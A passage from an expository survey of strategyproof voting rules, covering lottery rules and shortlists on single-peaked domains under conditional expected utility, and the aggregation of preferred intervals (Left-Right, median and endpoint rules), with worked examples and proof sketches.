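This is a yes-or-no vote at each point, except that a proposal can pass with some probability. By the 2002 theorem, a lottery rule is unanimous and strategyproof if and only if it has this form.

The table applies the formula to the running example. In every row, the ballot for a group of zero or one voter gives 10 for certain, and the ballot for a group of three or four gives 0 for certain. The rules differ only in the ballot for groups of two.

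| Fixed ballot for groups of two | Lottery with peaks 2, 3, 7 and 9 |
|---|---|
| 5 for certain | 5 for certain |
| 0 or 10, each with probability 1/2 | 3 or 7, each with probability 1/2 |
| 4 or 6, each with probability 1/2 | 4 or 6, each with probability 1/2 |
| Each whole number from 0 to 10 with probability 1/11 | 3 or 7, each with probability 4/11; 4, 5 or 6, each with probability 1/11 |

In the last row, no voter has a peak below 2 and only one has a peak below 3, so outcomes below 3 have no chance. Two voters have peaks at or below 3, and their fixed ballot gives the numbers from 0 to 3 a total probability of 4/11, so the outcome is 3 with probability 4/11.

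These rules are strategyproof because a voter who lies can only move probability away from his peak. If a voter with peak 3 reports 0, he joins the groups S(0), S(1) and S(2), and all other groups stay the same. This can raise the probability that the outcome is at most 0, 1 or 2, but it does not change the probability that the outcome is at most 3 or any higher number. Any probability that moves therefore goes from an outcome at or below his peak to a lower one. Similarly, if he reports a number above 3, he can only move probability from outcomes at or above his peak to higher ones.

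Drawing uniformly from the interval between the medians fails this test because the voter at 3 can make outcomes near 7 less likely by reporting 0, and his ballot should not have that effect.

#### Mixtures of ordinary rules

A designer can produce any of these lotteries by picking a generalised median voter scheme at random before the vote. The designer draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, then sets each group's parameter to the lowest x for which D_S(x) is at least u. Larger groups have lower parameters, as the min–max form requires. The outcome is at most x exactly when the parameter of S(x) is at most x, which happens when u is no greater than D_{S(x)}(x). This has probability D_{S(x)}(x), as in the formula. For the last row of the table, the draw amounts to placing the middle phantom at a random whole number.

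Peters, Roy and colleagues (2014) proved in *Probabilistic strategy-proof rules over single-peaked domains* that strategyproof lottery rules are mixtures of strategyproof rules without chance, including on smaller domains of single-peaked preferences. Their proof uses a theorem about flows through networks. Chance can make a rule fairer between voters or between directions on the scale, but the only strategyproof rules it adds are these mixtures.

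### Shortlists and priors

In many committees the rule returns a shortlist but does not set the probability that each alternative on it wins. Someone selects the winner from the shortlist later, perhaps after interviews or a new cost estimate. How a voter compares two shortlists then depends on how likely he thinks each alternative is to win.

Barberà, Dutta and Sen (2001), in *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences*, modelled this with conditional expected utility. A voter starts with a prior λ, which gives every alternative a positive probability. When the rule returns a set X, he rules out all alternatives outside X and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. For an alternative x in X, the updated probability is

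λ(x) / (the sum of λ(y) over all y in X).

His utility for the set is the average of his utilities for its members, weighted by these probabilities.

In *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026) give an example in which a voter has utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for alternatives a, b and c. The table compares equal prior probabilities with a prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

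| Set | Utility with equal probabilities | Utility with the uneven prior |
|---|---|---|
| c alone | 3 | 3 |
| b and c | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| b alone | 2 | 2 |
| a, b and c | 2 | 1.7 |
| a and c | 2 | 1.57 |
| a and b | 1.5 | 1.375 |
| a alone | 1 | 1 |

With equal probabilities, the voter is indifferent between b alone, the pair of a and c, and the whole set. The uneven prior breaks both ties because it makes a, his least favourite, the most likely winner whenever a is on the shortlist.

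This preference extension can rank sets that the best–worst extension leaves unranked. But two voters with the same ranking of alternatives and the same prior can still rank sets differently, for example if one likes his second choice almost as much as his first and the other does not. A strategyproof rule must prevent both of them from gaining by lying.

### Unions of two rules

Rodríguez-Álvarez studied which rules are strategyproof for such voters when their preferences over alternatives are single-peaked. A union min–max rule runs two efficient generalised median voter schemes on the same ballots and returns both outcomes, or a single alternative if the outcomes coincide. The rule that returns the lower and upper medians is an example.

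If the prior is uniform, giving every alternative the same probability, every union min–max rule is strategyproof. Its result is equivalent to a fair coin toss between the two schemes, so if they select different outcomes, each has a probability of 1/2. An honest ballot is a voter's best choice under each scheme, so it is also the best choice under the coin toss.

Unions of three schemes do not have this property. Suppose three voters have peaks 0, 0 and 10, and the rule returns every reported peak. The shortlist is {0, 10}, and each outcome has a chance of 1/2. If one of the voters at 0 reports 1, the shortlist becomes {0, 1, 10}, and the chance of 10 falls to 1/3. If his utilities are 1 for outcome 0, 0.9 for outcome 1 and 0 for outcome 10, this lie raises his expected utility from 0.5 to about 0.63. He would have no reason to lie if chance selected one of the three schemes with equal probability,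 because honest reports would then give 0 a chance of 2/3. The shortlist does not record how many schemes selected 0.

Different pairs of schemes can produce the same union. With two voters, for example, the rule that selects voter 1's peak and the rule that selects voter 2's peak together return both reported peaks, and so do the smallest-peak and largest-peak rules. Rodríguez-Álvarez shows that one can always choose the pair so that one scheme gives the lower outcome and the other the higher. For each group, the lower scheme uses the smaller of the two original parameters and the upper scheme uses the larger. From here on, α_S and β_S are the lower and upper schemes' parameters for group S.

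A union min–max rule then selects the same two ends as a generalised median correspondence but leaves out everything between them. If the rest of the committee is evenly divided, a voter at 5 finds his favourite in the correspondence's interval [3, 7] but not in the union rule's shortlist {3, 7}.

### When some alternatives are likelier than others

When the prior is uneven, a voter may gain by reporting a peak other than his own. Rodríguez-Álvarez illustrates this with two voters, the outcomes −1, 0 and 1, and the rule that returns both reported peaks. The prior probability is 0.1 for outcome 0 and 0.45 for each of the others. Voter 1's utility is 1 for outcome 0, 0.9 for outcome −1 and 0 for outcome 1. Voter 2's peak is outcome 1.

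| Voter 1's report | Shortlist | Updated probabilities | Voter 1's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | {0, 1} | 2/11 for 0, 9/11 for 1 | 0.18 |
| −1 | {−1, 1} | 1/2 for −1, 1/2 for 1 | 0.45 |

Outcome 0 is voter 1's favourite but is unlikely to beat 1 in the final choice. By nominating −1 instead, he gets an alternative that is nearly as good for him and much more likely to beat 1. With a uniform prior, however, his honest ballot would give him 0.5 and the false one 0.45, so he would report honestly.

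The rule also fails under less uneven priors. Let ε be the prior probability of outcome 0, and let −1 and 1 be equally likely. If voter 1 reports 0, the updated probability of 0 is 2ε/(1+ε), which is below 1/2 whenever ε is below 1/3. A voter with peak 0 who likes −1 almost as much then gains by reporting −1. If ε is above 1/3, a voter with peak −1 who likes 0 almost as much gains by reporting 0, so only ε = 1/3 removes both incentives.

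Voters who look only at the best or worst outcome would not lie here, because the problem arises only when voters weigh probabilities. An optimist with peak 0 prefers {0, 1} to {−1, 1}, and a pessimist likes the two equally, since 1 is the worst outcome in both.

#### The theorem for any prior

Rodríguez-Álvarez assumes that the outcomes are whole numbers in a finite range and that all voters share a prior λ. His theorem says that a rule is strategyproof and unanimous exactly when it is a union min–max rule and, for every group S, at least one of the following is true:

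- The parameters α_S and β_S are equal or adjacent.
- The prior gives the same probability to every outcome from α_S to β_S.

If the prior is uniform, the second condition always holds, so the strategyproof and unanimous rules are exactly the union min–max rules. This also holds on a continuous scale, because the shortlists are finite and their members can still be equally likely.

If the rule must be strategyproof for voters with any prior, it cannot rely on the second condition, so each group's two parameters must be equal or adjacent. The rule then always returns either a single outcome or two neighbouring ones.

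The table shows this for an anonymous rule in the running example. The lower and upper schemes each have three phantoms, with the first at 0 and the last at 10.

| Outcomes with equal prior probabilities | Middle phantom of the lower scheme | Middle phantom of the upper scheme | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from 0 to 10 | 0 | 10 | {3, 7} |
| Only 4, 5 and 6 | 4 | 6 | {4, 6} |
| None | 5 | 6 | {5, 6} |

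Each row gives one of the permitted choices of phantoms for its prior. With the phantoms in the last row, the rule returns 5 and 6 whenever two voters have peaks at or below 5 and the other two have peaks at or above 6, however far apart the two pairs of peaks are.

This limits the use of shortlists in Rodríguez-Álvarez's example of 100 evenly divided voters. Suppose half are at 2 and half at 9, and let S be the group at 2. If the rule returns {2, 9}, the lower scheme selects 2 and the upper scheme selects 9, so α_S is at most 2 and β_S is at least 9. The prior must then give the same probability to all eight outcomes from 2 to 9. That is reasonable if the committee will draw the winner at random. If it will decide using new information, voters have no reason to think these outcomes are equally likely, and the rule may give some of them a reason to lie.

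#### Why neighbouring outcomes are safe

A voter's peak can never lie strictly between two neighbouring outcomes, so he never has to choose between nominating his peak and influencing the odds. Suppose the shortlist is {5, 6} and a voter has peak 3. He can only move the shortlist up. Changing it to 6 alone removes 5, the better outcome, and changing it to {6, 7} also adds 7, which is worse than both.

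If his peak is 5 instead, he might want to replace 5 with an outcome more likely to be chosen over 6. But reporting a number below 5 leaves the upper outcome at 6, and the lower outcome must stay within one step of the upper one. The shortlist therefore remains {5, 6}.

The argument assumes only that adding an alternative better than everything in a set improves the set, and that adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Karmokar and colleagues write that Gärdenfors introduced this principle in 1976. The rules for neighbouring outcomes are strategyproof under any preference extension that follows it, so exact probabilities are not needed.

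### Why no other rules work

The hard part of the theorem is showing that every strategyproof and unanimous rule has this form. To prove this, Rodríguez-Álvarez turns the rule for shortlists into a lottery rule, an approach that Feldman used in 1980 for equal probabilities. At every profile, the lottery gives each shortlisted outcome its updated probability and all other outcomes zero. A voter's expected utility from the lottery equals his utility for the shortlist, so the lottery rule is strategyproof too. It is also unanimous, because when all peaks are at x, the shortlist contains only x.

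The 2002 theorem implies that the lottery rule has fixed probabilistic ballots, so its lotteries depend only on the voters' peaks. The shortlist is the set of outcomes with positive probability, so it also depends only on the peaks. The tops-only property follows from the theorem, so the designer does not have to assume it.

#### At most two outcomes

The proof next compares the two descriptions of the probabilities. Suppose the rule returned {2, 5, 9} at some profile, and move every ballot below 5 up to 5. The fixed-ballot formula then has two consequences:

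1. Outcomes below 5 have no chance of winning, because no voter has a peak below 5.
2. The chance of 9 stays the same, because the group of voters with peaks at or below x has not changed for any x from 5 upwards.

The new shortlist is therefore {5, 9}. But when a shortlist loses a member, updating the prior raises the chances of the remaining members. With a uniform prior, the chance of 9 would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, which contradicts the second consequence. An uneven prior changes these numbers but leads to the same contradiction.

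Rodríguez-Álvarez applies this argument to profiles in which every voter reports 0 or 10, to show that each fixed ballot gives positive probability to at most two outcomes. The argument also works at every other profile, so the rule never returns more than two outcomes.

For each group S, let α_S be the lower and β_S the higher of the outcomes that its fixed ballot allows. (They are equal if it allows only one.) The lowest outcome on the shortlist is the first x at which the fixed-ballot formula gives a positive probability, which is the first x with α_{S(x)} ≤ x. This is the min–max outcome with parameters α. The highest outcome on the shortlist is the first x at which the formula gives a probability of 1, which is the min–max outcome with parameters β. The shortlist has at most two members, so it contains no other outcomes.

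#### Why the prior must be level

The last step generalises the example with −1, 0 and 1. Suppose everyone in S reports 0 and everyone else reports 10, so that the shortlist is {α_S, β_S}, and let z be an outcome strictly between the two. If the members of S change their reports from 0 to z one at a time, the upper outcome stays at β_S while the lower one rises from α_S to z, possibly in several steps.

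Suppose one of these steps replaced the lower outcome with one that had a higher prior probability. A voter with peak 0 who liked the old and new lower outcomes almost equally would gain by reporting z, because this would reduce the chance of β_S. If the new outcome had a lower prior probability, a voter with peak z who liked the two almost equally would gain by reporting 0. Every step must therefore keep the prior probability of the lower outcome the same, so z has the same prior probability as α_S.

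By moving the other voters down from 10, we can show by the same argument that z has the same prior probability as β_S. This holds for every outcome z between the two parameters. If the parameters are neighbours, there is no outcome between them, and the prior does not matter.

### Ballots that rank sets

A ballot that ranks only single alternatives cannot show that voter 1 in the earlier example prefers {−1, 1} to {0, 1}. Ingalagavi and Sadhukhan (2023), in *On a class of strategy-proof social choice correspondences with single-peaked utility functions*, let voters report their preferences over sets. A rule can then treat two voters differently even if they rank single alternatives the same way.

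Preferences over sets can come from two domains. In the narrower one, voters think all members of a set are equally likely to win, and in the broader one, voters may have any prior. Among rules that depend only on voters' top choices, the strategyproof and unanimous rules on the narrower domain are the union min–max rules. On the broader domain, they are the union min–max rules whose parameters are equal or adjacent for every group of voters.

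A rule is tops-only here if its result depends only on each voter's favourite set. Under conditional expected utility, that set contains only the voter's peak, since any other alternative in it would be worse and have a positive chance of being chosen. A tops-only rule therefore ignores the additional information on the ballots, which is why Ingalagavi and Sadhukhan find the same rules as Rodríguez-Álvarez does for ordinary rankings.

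But when ballots rank sets, a strategyproof and unanimous rule need not be tops-only. Ingalagavi and Sadhukhan give an example of such a rule on the broader domain that is not a union of min–max rules. The proof by lotteries does not rule out this example, because the 2002 theorem applies to rules that use only voters' rankings of single alternatives. If a rule also uses voters' preferences over sets, the corresponding lottery can change while those rankings stay the same.

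In *On single-peakedness and strategy-proofness* (2017), Rodríguez-Álvarez restricts the shortlists to single alternatives and pairs of neighbouring ones. He proves that every strategyproof and unanimous rule is then tops-only, even though voters report preferences over sets, and that it is a union of two min–max schemes with equal or adjacent parameters. The theorem assumes neither tops-onlyness nor expected utility.

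Neither theorem implies the other. The 2017 theorem covers more ways of comparing sets but assumes that shortlists contain only neighbours. The later theorem lets the rule return any finite set and shows that, when voters may have any prior, a strategyproof and unanimous rule can return a pair only if its members are neighbours.

### Without single-peaked preferences

Almost all of these rules become manipulable if voters may rank the alternatives in any order. In another paper from 2025, *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences for conditional expected utility maximizers*, Rodríguez-Álvarez considers voters who share a prior and report preferences over sets of at least three alternatives. For all but exceptional priors, only dictatorial rules are strategyproof and unanimous. A uniform prior, one of the exceptions, also allows bidictatorial rules, which return the favourites of two fixed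 voters and ignore everyone else.

Barberà, Dutta and Sen had found the same split in results in 2001 for voters who need not share a prior. If each voter may have any prior, only dictatorships are unanimous and strategyproof. Some rules that let two voters share power also meet both conditions if all voters treat the members of a set as equally likely.

On a line, a bidictatorial rule is one of many union min–max rules. Another returns the lower and upper medians and gives every voter the same power. But when preferences need not be single-peaked, no strategyproof and unanimous rule treats three or more voters alike, even with a uniform prior.

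Single-peakedness on a line is also hard to replace with a similar condition in several dimensions. Suppose a committee divides a budget among three or more projects, and every voter prefers a compromise between two different budgets to the worse of the two. Rodríguez-Álvarez proves that if chance selects each budget in the returned set with equal probability, the only strategyproof and unanimous rules for such preferences are again dictatorial or bidictatorial.

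The proof uses a 2002 result by Dutta, Peters and Sen that every strategyproof and unanimous lottery rule in this setting is a random dictatorship, which picks each voter with a fixed probability and selects that voter's favourite. Three voters cannot share power if the lottery comes from a shortlist. When all three have different favourites, the shortlist gives each favourite a chance of 1/3. If two of the voters then switch to the same favourite, a random dictatorship would give it a chance of 2/3, but a shortlist of two alternatives gives each a chance of 1/2.

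#### Drawing the shortlist itself by lot

A rule could also use chance twice, first to draw a shortlist and then to select the winner from it. Karmokar and colleagues study such rules without assuming single-peakedness. They call a rule strategyproof if, under the voter's ranking of sets, the lottery over shortlists from an honest ballot stochastically dominates the lottery from any other ballot.

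| How voters see the chances within a shortlist | Voters | Alternatives | Strategyproof and unanimous rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prior | 2 or more | 3 or more | Random dictatorships |
| Equal chances | 2 or 3 | 3 or more | Random bidictatorships |
| Equal chances | 4 or more | 3 | Coalition-weighted rules |
| Equal chances | 4 or more | 4 or more | Random bidictatorships |

A random bidictatorship draws a pair of voters with fixed probabilities and returns a shortlist of their favourites. It may draw the same voter twice, and the shortlist then contains only that voter's favourite. Under a coalition-weighted rule, an alternative's probability depends on which voters rank it first.

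With exactly three alternatives and four or more voters, some coalition-weighted rules are not mixtures of deterministic strategyproof rules. In every other case in the table, all rules that draw the shortlist by lot are such mixtures. Rules that choose a single outcome on a line by lottery are also all such mixtures, but the designer can mix any generalised median voter schemes, not only dictatorships.

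## When the interval itself is what voters care about

A committee that sets the start and end of a meeting chooses an interval, and nobody later picks a single point from it. Each member has a favourite interval, such as 10:00 to 17:00, and cares about both ends. Comparing intervals by their best and worst points would not capture these preferences. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, starts instead from preferences over whole intervals.

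### Preferences over intervals

An interval lies between two others if its left end is between their left ends and its right end is between their right ends, with equality allowed. A voter's preference over intervals is single-peaked if the voter has one favourite and strictly prefers an interval B to a different interval C whenever B lies between the favourite and C. For example, a voter with such a preference whose favourite meeting runs from 10:00 to 17:00 prefers a meeting from 12:00 to 18:00 over one from 14:00 to 20:00.

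The definition does not determine how a member who wants a meeting from 10:00 to 17:00 compares one from 10:00 to 20:00 with one from 14:00 to 17:00. Two members with this same favourite may rank these two differently, because one cares mainly about the start and the other mainly about the end.

Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti defined such preferences in 1993 for outcomes with several dimensions. *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting over Connected Coalitions* (Block, 2009) applies them to coalitions of parties adjacent on the left–right spectrum. *Aggregating value ranges* (Farfel and Conitzer, 2011) applies them to climatologists who each report a range for future warming.

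Block points out that no ordering of the intervals along a line would make these preferences single-peaked in the ordinary sense. On a line, a voter's second choice must be next to his peak, so there are at most two possible second choices. But a voter whose favourite coalition is parties 2, 3 and 4 has four, since he may prefer to add or drop a party at either end.

### One fixed interval for each group

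Moulin's min–max form has one number for every group of voters. Yu's Left-Right rules have a fixed interval [a_S, b_S] for every group S, and apply the min–max formula to each end:

left end = min over all groups S of max(a_S, the left ends reported in S)

right end = min over all groups S of max(b_S, the right ends reported in S).

Enlarging a group never raises either end of its fixed interval.

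Suppose three voters book a hall that is open from hour 0 to hour 10. Voters 1, 2 and 3 have favourite intervals [2, 8], [4, 6] and [0, 7], and the rule gives voter 1 more power than the others.

| Group | Fixed interval | Largest left end | Largest right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | [10, 10] | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | [4, 8] | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | [6, 9] | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | [6, 9] | 6 | 9 |
| 1 and 2 | [3, 5] | 4 | 8 |
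| 1 and 3 | [3, 5] | 3 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | [5, 6] | 5 | 7 |
| All three | [0, 0] | 4 | 8 |

The smallest number in the third column is 3 and the smallest in the fourth is 7, so the outcome is [3, 7]. The group of voters 1 and 3 determines the start of the interval, and the group of voters 2 and 3 determines the end.

Voter 2 wants a later start and an earlier end, but he cannot get either by lying. The group of voters 1 and 3 keeps the start at 3 or earlier whatever he reports. The end cannot fall below 7, because every group's right-hand result is at least 7 even without his number.

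#### Why the left end never passes the right end

Each number in the formula for the left end is at or below the corresponding number in the formula for the right end. This holds for the voters' numbers because each voter's left end is at or below his right end, and it holds for a_S and b_S because they form an interval. Increasing the numbers in a maximum or minimum cannot lower the result, so the left end of the outcome is at or below its right end.

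Two strategyproof rules chosen separately, one for each endpoint, can fail to produce an interval. Suppose voter 1 decides when the meeting starts and voter 2 decides when it ends. Neither has a reason to lie about the time he controls, but if voter 1 chooses 8 and voter 2 chooses 2, the meeting ends before it starts. In the formula, the group containing only voter 2 would have a left parameter of 10 and a right parameter of 0.

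Generalised median correspondences satisfy the same restriction on their parameters. If every voter's favourite interval is a single point, a Left-Right rule returns the same interval as the generalised median correspondence with the same parameters.

### The four theorems

In Yu's model, the possible outcomes are all closed intervals within a fixed stretch of the line, including single points. A rule is tops-only here if its outcome depends only on the voters' favourite intervals.

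| Properties | Rules that have them |
|---|---|
| Strategyproof, tops-only | The Left-Right rules |
| Strategyproof, tops-only, anonymous | The generalised median rules, which take the median of n reported and n+1 fixed intervals at each end |
| Strategyproof, tops-only, anonymous, efficient | The median of the reported endpoints if the number of voters is odd; none if it is even |
| Group strategyproof, tops-only | One-sided Left-Right rules and quasi-dictatorial rules |

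For the first theorem, Yu shows that a tops-only rule is strategyproof exactly when the honest outcome always lies between the voter's favourite interval and any outcome he could get by lying. If it does, single-peakedness makes the honest outcome at least as good for him. Otherwise, Yu constructs a utility function with the same favourite under which the voter prefers the outcome of the lie.

The left end of the outcome therefore depends only on the reported left ends. *The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2025) also proves this. Suppose two of a voter's possible ballots both start at 4, and the outcome starts at x with the first and at y with the second. If the first ballot is honest, x must lie between 4 and y. If the second is honest, y must lie between 4 and x. Both can be true only if x equals y. The same argument works for the right ends.

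Each end therefore follows a strategyproof rule for single outcomes, so it has the min–max form by Moulin's theorem. The parameters a_S and b_S form an interval for the same reason as in a generalised median correspondence. Yu reaches the same conclusion by repeating Moulin's induction with intervals in place of numbers.

### Anonymous rules and endpoint rules

As with single outcomes, anonymity gives groups of the same size the same parameters, so the min–max formula for each end becomes a median. Miller proved the theorem for anonymous rules by applying Moulin's result to each end. In Miller's version, the outcomes are bounded open intervals of the real line, and the fixed intervals may be unbounded.

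Miller is interested in legal standards of tolerance. To decide whether a statement about someone's politics is defamatory, for example, a court may have to combine different views about which positions are respectable. A majority vote on each position can give an incoherent answer. If three people accept the ranges from 1 to 6, from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5, a majority accepts positions from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5, but not those in between. Calling someone a moderate could then be defamatory even though placing him further left or right would not be.

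Endpoint rules avoid this by combining the ends instead of the points. For fixed whole numbers p and q, they return the interval from the p-th lowest left end to the q-th highest right end. With p = q = 2, the three ranges give the interval from 2 to 5.

The numbers p and q must satisfy p + q ≤ n + 1, which guarantees that the q-th highest right end is at or above the p-th lowest left end. At least n − p + 1 voters have left ends at or above the p-th lowest, so their right ends are also at or above it. Since q is at most n − p + 1, the q-th highest right end must be too. With three voters, six rules satisfy this condition.

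| p | q | Result for [2, 8], [4, 6] and [0, 7] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [0, 8] |
| 1 | 2 | [0, 7] |
| 1 | 3 | [0, 6] |
| 2 | 1 | [2, 8] |
| 2 | 2 | [2, 7] |
| 3 | 1 | [4, 8] |

Choosing p = q = 3 would return the hours that suit everyone, here [4, 6], but there may be no such hours.

As a generalised median rule, an endpoint rule has p fixed intervals at the top of the scale, q at the bottom, and n + 1 − p − q that cover the whole scale. Miller proves that, on the whole real line, endpoint rules are the only anonymous and strategyproof rules for which shifting every ballot by the same amount also shifts the outcome by that amount. A fixed interval with an end at 3, for instance, could hold the outcome at 3 while all the ballots moved. Averaging the left ends and the right ends separately also gives an outcome that moves with the ballots, but voters can manipulate averages.

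Miller's other characterisation requires anonymity, continuity, ordinality and the condition that if every voter widens his interval, the result still contains all its original points. It does not use strategyproofness. This suits the legal application better, since people do not usually report their standards to a court and so have little chance to misreport them.

### Odd and even electorates

A designer who wants an anonymous, efficient and strategyproof rule for single outcomes can place n−1 phantoms anywhere on the scale. For intervals, the same requirements leave no choice. If the number of voters is odd, the rule must return the interval from the median of the voters' left ends to the median of their right ends.

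Block showed that taking the median left end and the median right end is strategyproof, anonymous and efficient for an odd number of voters and a finite list of parties. In Block's example, five voters favour {2}, {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The median left end is 2 and the median right end is 4, so the outcome is {2, 3, 4}, which is no voter's favourite. Yu adds that, on a continuous scale, no other rule has all three properties.

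To see why the median is efficient, suppose that the outcome is [l, r] and someone proposes an interval with a later start and a later end. Any voter whose favourite starts at or before l and ends at or before r will object, because [l, r] lies between his favourite and the proposal. At least one such voter exists, because l is the median start and r is the median end, so at most (n−1)/2 favourites start after l and at most (n−1)/2 end after r, which excludes at most n−1 of the n voters. The same counting argument shows that some voter will object to a proposal that moves the ends in any other combination of directions.

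#### Why nothing works for four voters

Suppose there are four voters on the scale from 0 to 10. By the anonymous theorem, the rule takes medians of the reports and five fixed intervals. An efficient rule must return any interval that all voters favour, so one fixed interval must be the point 0 and another the point 10. These two cancel each other in the medians, which leaves three fixed intervals.

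Each of those three fixed intervals must also be the point 0 or the point 10. To see this, suppose some voters favour 0 and the rest favour 10. The outcome is then one of the three intervals, depending on how many voters favour each point.

- If that interval is [3, 7], all four voters may prefer the point 5. Those who favour 0 gain an earlier end, and those who favour 10 gain a later start.
- If it is the point 5, all four may prefer [0, 10], which starts exactly where one side wants and ends exactly where the other side wants.

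The same arguments exclude every other fixed interval except the two points at the ends of the scale. If those points are the only fixed intervals, the rule must return the interval from the k-th lowest left end to the k-th lowest right end, with the same k for both.

Yu's profile for the even case also excludes these rules. Two voters favour [0, 10] and the other two favour the point 5. The left ends are 0, 0, 5 and 5, and the right ends are 5, 5, 10 and 10. The outcome is [0, 5] if k is 1 or 2, and [5, 10] if k is 3 or 4.

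| Favourite | What [0, 5] gets right | What [5, 10] gets right |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 10] | The start | The end |
| The point 5 | The end | The start |

Suppose the voters who favour [0, 10] care mainly about the end and those who favour 5 care mainly about the start. All four then prefer [5, 10] to [0, 5]. If their priorities are reversed, all four prefer [0, 5] to [5, 10]. A tops-only rule returns the same interval in both cases, so it is inefficient in one of them. The same contradiction arises for any even number of voters split equally between the two favourites.

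An odd number of voters cannot split equally between two outcomes. If three voters favour [0, 10] and two favour 5, the median returns [0, 10], the majority's favourite.

A committee of four can avoid the problem by giving up anonymity. If the chair's ballot counts twice, the median of the five ballots is strategyproof and efficient.

Letting the rule use more than the voters' favourites does not help, because every strategyproof rule that can return all intervals is tops-only when preferences are continuous. Yu shows this using a 1998 theorem by Barberà, Massó and Serizawa. *Generalized median solutions, strategy-proofness and strictly convex norms* (1993) reports the same odd–even pattern for committees that choose a point in the plane, when voters care only about its distance from their favourite point.

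### Why efficiency demands more here

Klaus and Protopapas assume that voters compare intervals by their best and worst points and never accept a loss on one in return for a gain on the other. Under this assumption, many anonymous and strategyproof rules are efficient, including when the number of voters is even.

Each voter has a complete ranking of intervals and may accept a worse start for a better end. A tops-only rule uses only each voter's favorite interval, which doesn't show how much of one the voter would give up for the other, so its outcome must be efficient for every trade-off voters might be willing to make.

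Suppose the four voters in the running example have the single points 2, 3, 7 and 9 as their favourite intervals. The interval [3, 7], from the lower median to the upper median, is efficient by Klaus and Protopapas's standard. But if the voters at 2 and 3 care mainly about the right end and those at 7 and 9 care mainly about the left end, all four prefer the point 5 to [3, 7]. If these priorities are reversed, all four prefer [3, 7].

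In *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules*, Nehring and Puppe proved that, for a large class of preferences based on betweenness, efficient and strategyproof rules are almost dictatorial when outcomes have more than two dimensions. Intervals have two dimensions, one for each end, so the median can still be efficient.

### Groups that exchange one end for the other

The same willingness to trade one endpoint against the other lets groups manipulate the median. Take the three voters who favour [2, 8], [4, 6] and [0, 7], whose median is [2, 7]. Voter 1 already has the start he wants but would like a later end, and voter 2 would like a later start. If both report [4, 8], that becomes the outcome.

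Suppose voter 1 counts each hour of error at the end three times as heavily as an hour at the start, while voter 2 counts them equally. Voter 1's total falls from 3 to 2 because a two-hour error at the start replaces a one-hour error at the end. Voter 2's total also falls from 3 to 2. Both strictly gain, although neither could have gained by lying alone.

Only two kinds of Left-Right rule are group strategyproof:

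- A one-sided rule never changes one of the ends. For example, the meeting may always finish at 10, while a min–max rule chooses the start.
- A quasi-dictatorial rule listens to one voter and takes the median of his interval and two fixed intervals at each end. With fixed intervals [1, 4] and [6, 9], he can choose a start from 1 to 6 and an end from 4 to 9.

Yu first proves the theorem for two voters by showing that every other Left-Right rule gives both voters a reason to lie together when they have certain favourites. Yu then adds another voter by fixing one ballot at an end of the scale and applying the earlier result to the remaining voters.

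With two or more voters, an anonymous and group strategyproof rule must be one-sided. A one-sided rule cannot return every interval, so it is not efficient. So no rule is anonymous, efficient and group strategyproof, even when the number of voters is odd.

Yu's condition forbids only lies from which every member of the group strictly gains. Klaus and Protopapas use a stronger condition, which also forbids lies that help one member and leave the others no worse off. Most Left-Right rules fail even Yu's condition, which every generalised median correspondence meets.

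For Left-Right rules, the stronger condition would not shrink the list further. Under a one-sided rule, only one end of the interval can move, and any group that moves it by lying includes someone who is strictly worse off, as with single outcomes. Under a quasi-dictatorial rule, only the quasi-dictator can change the outcome, and he is strictly worse off if he changes it by lying.
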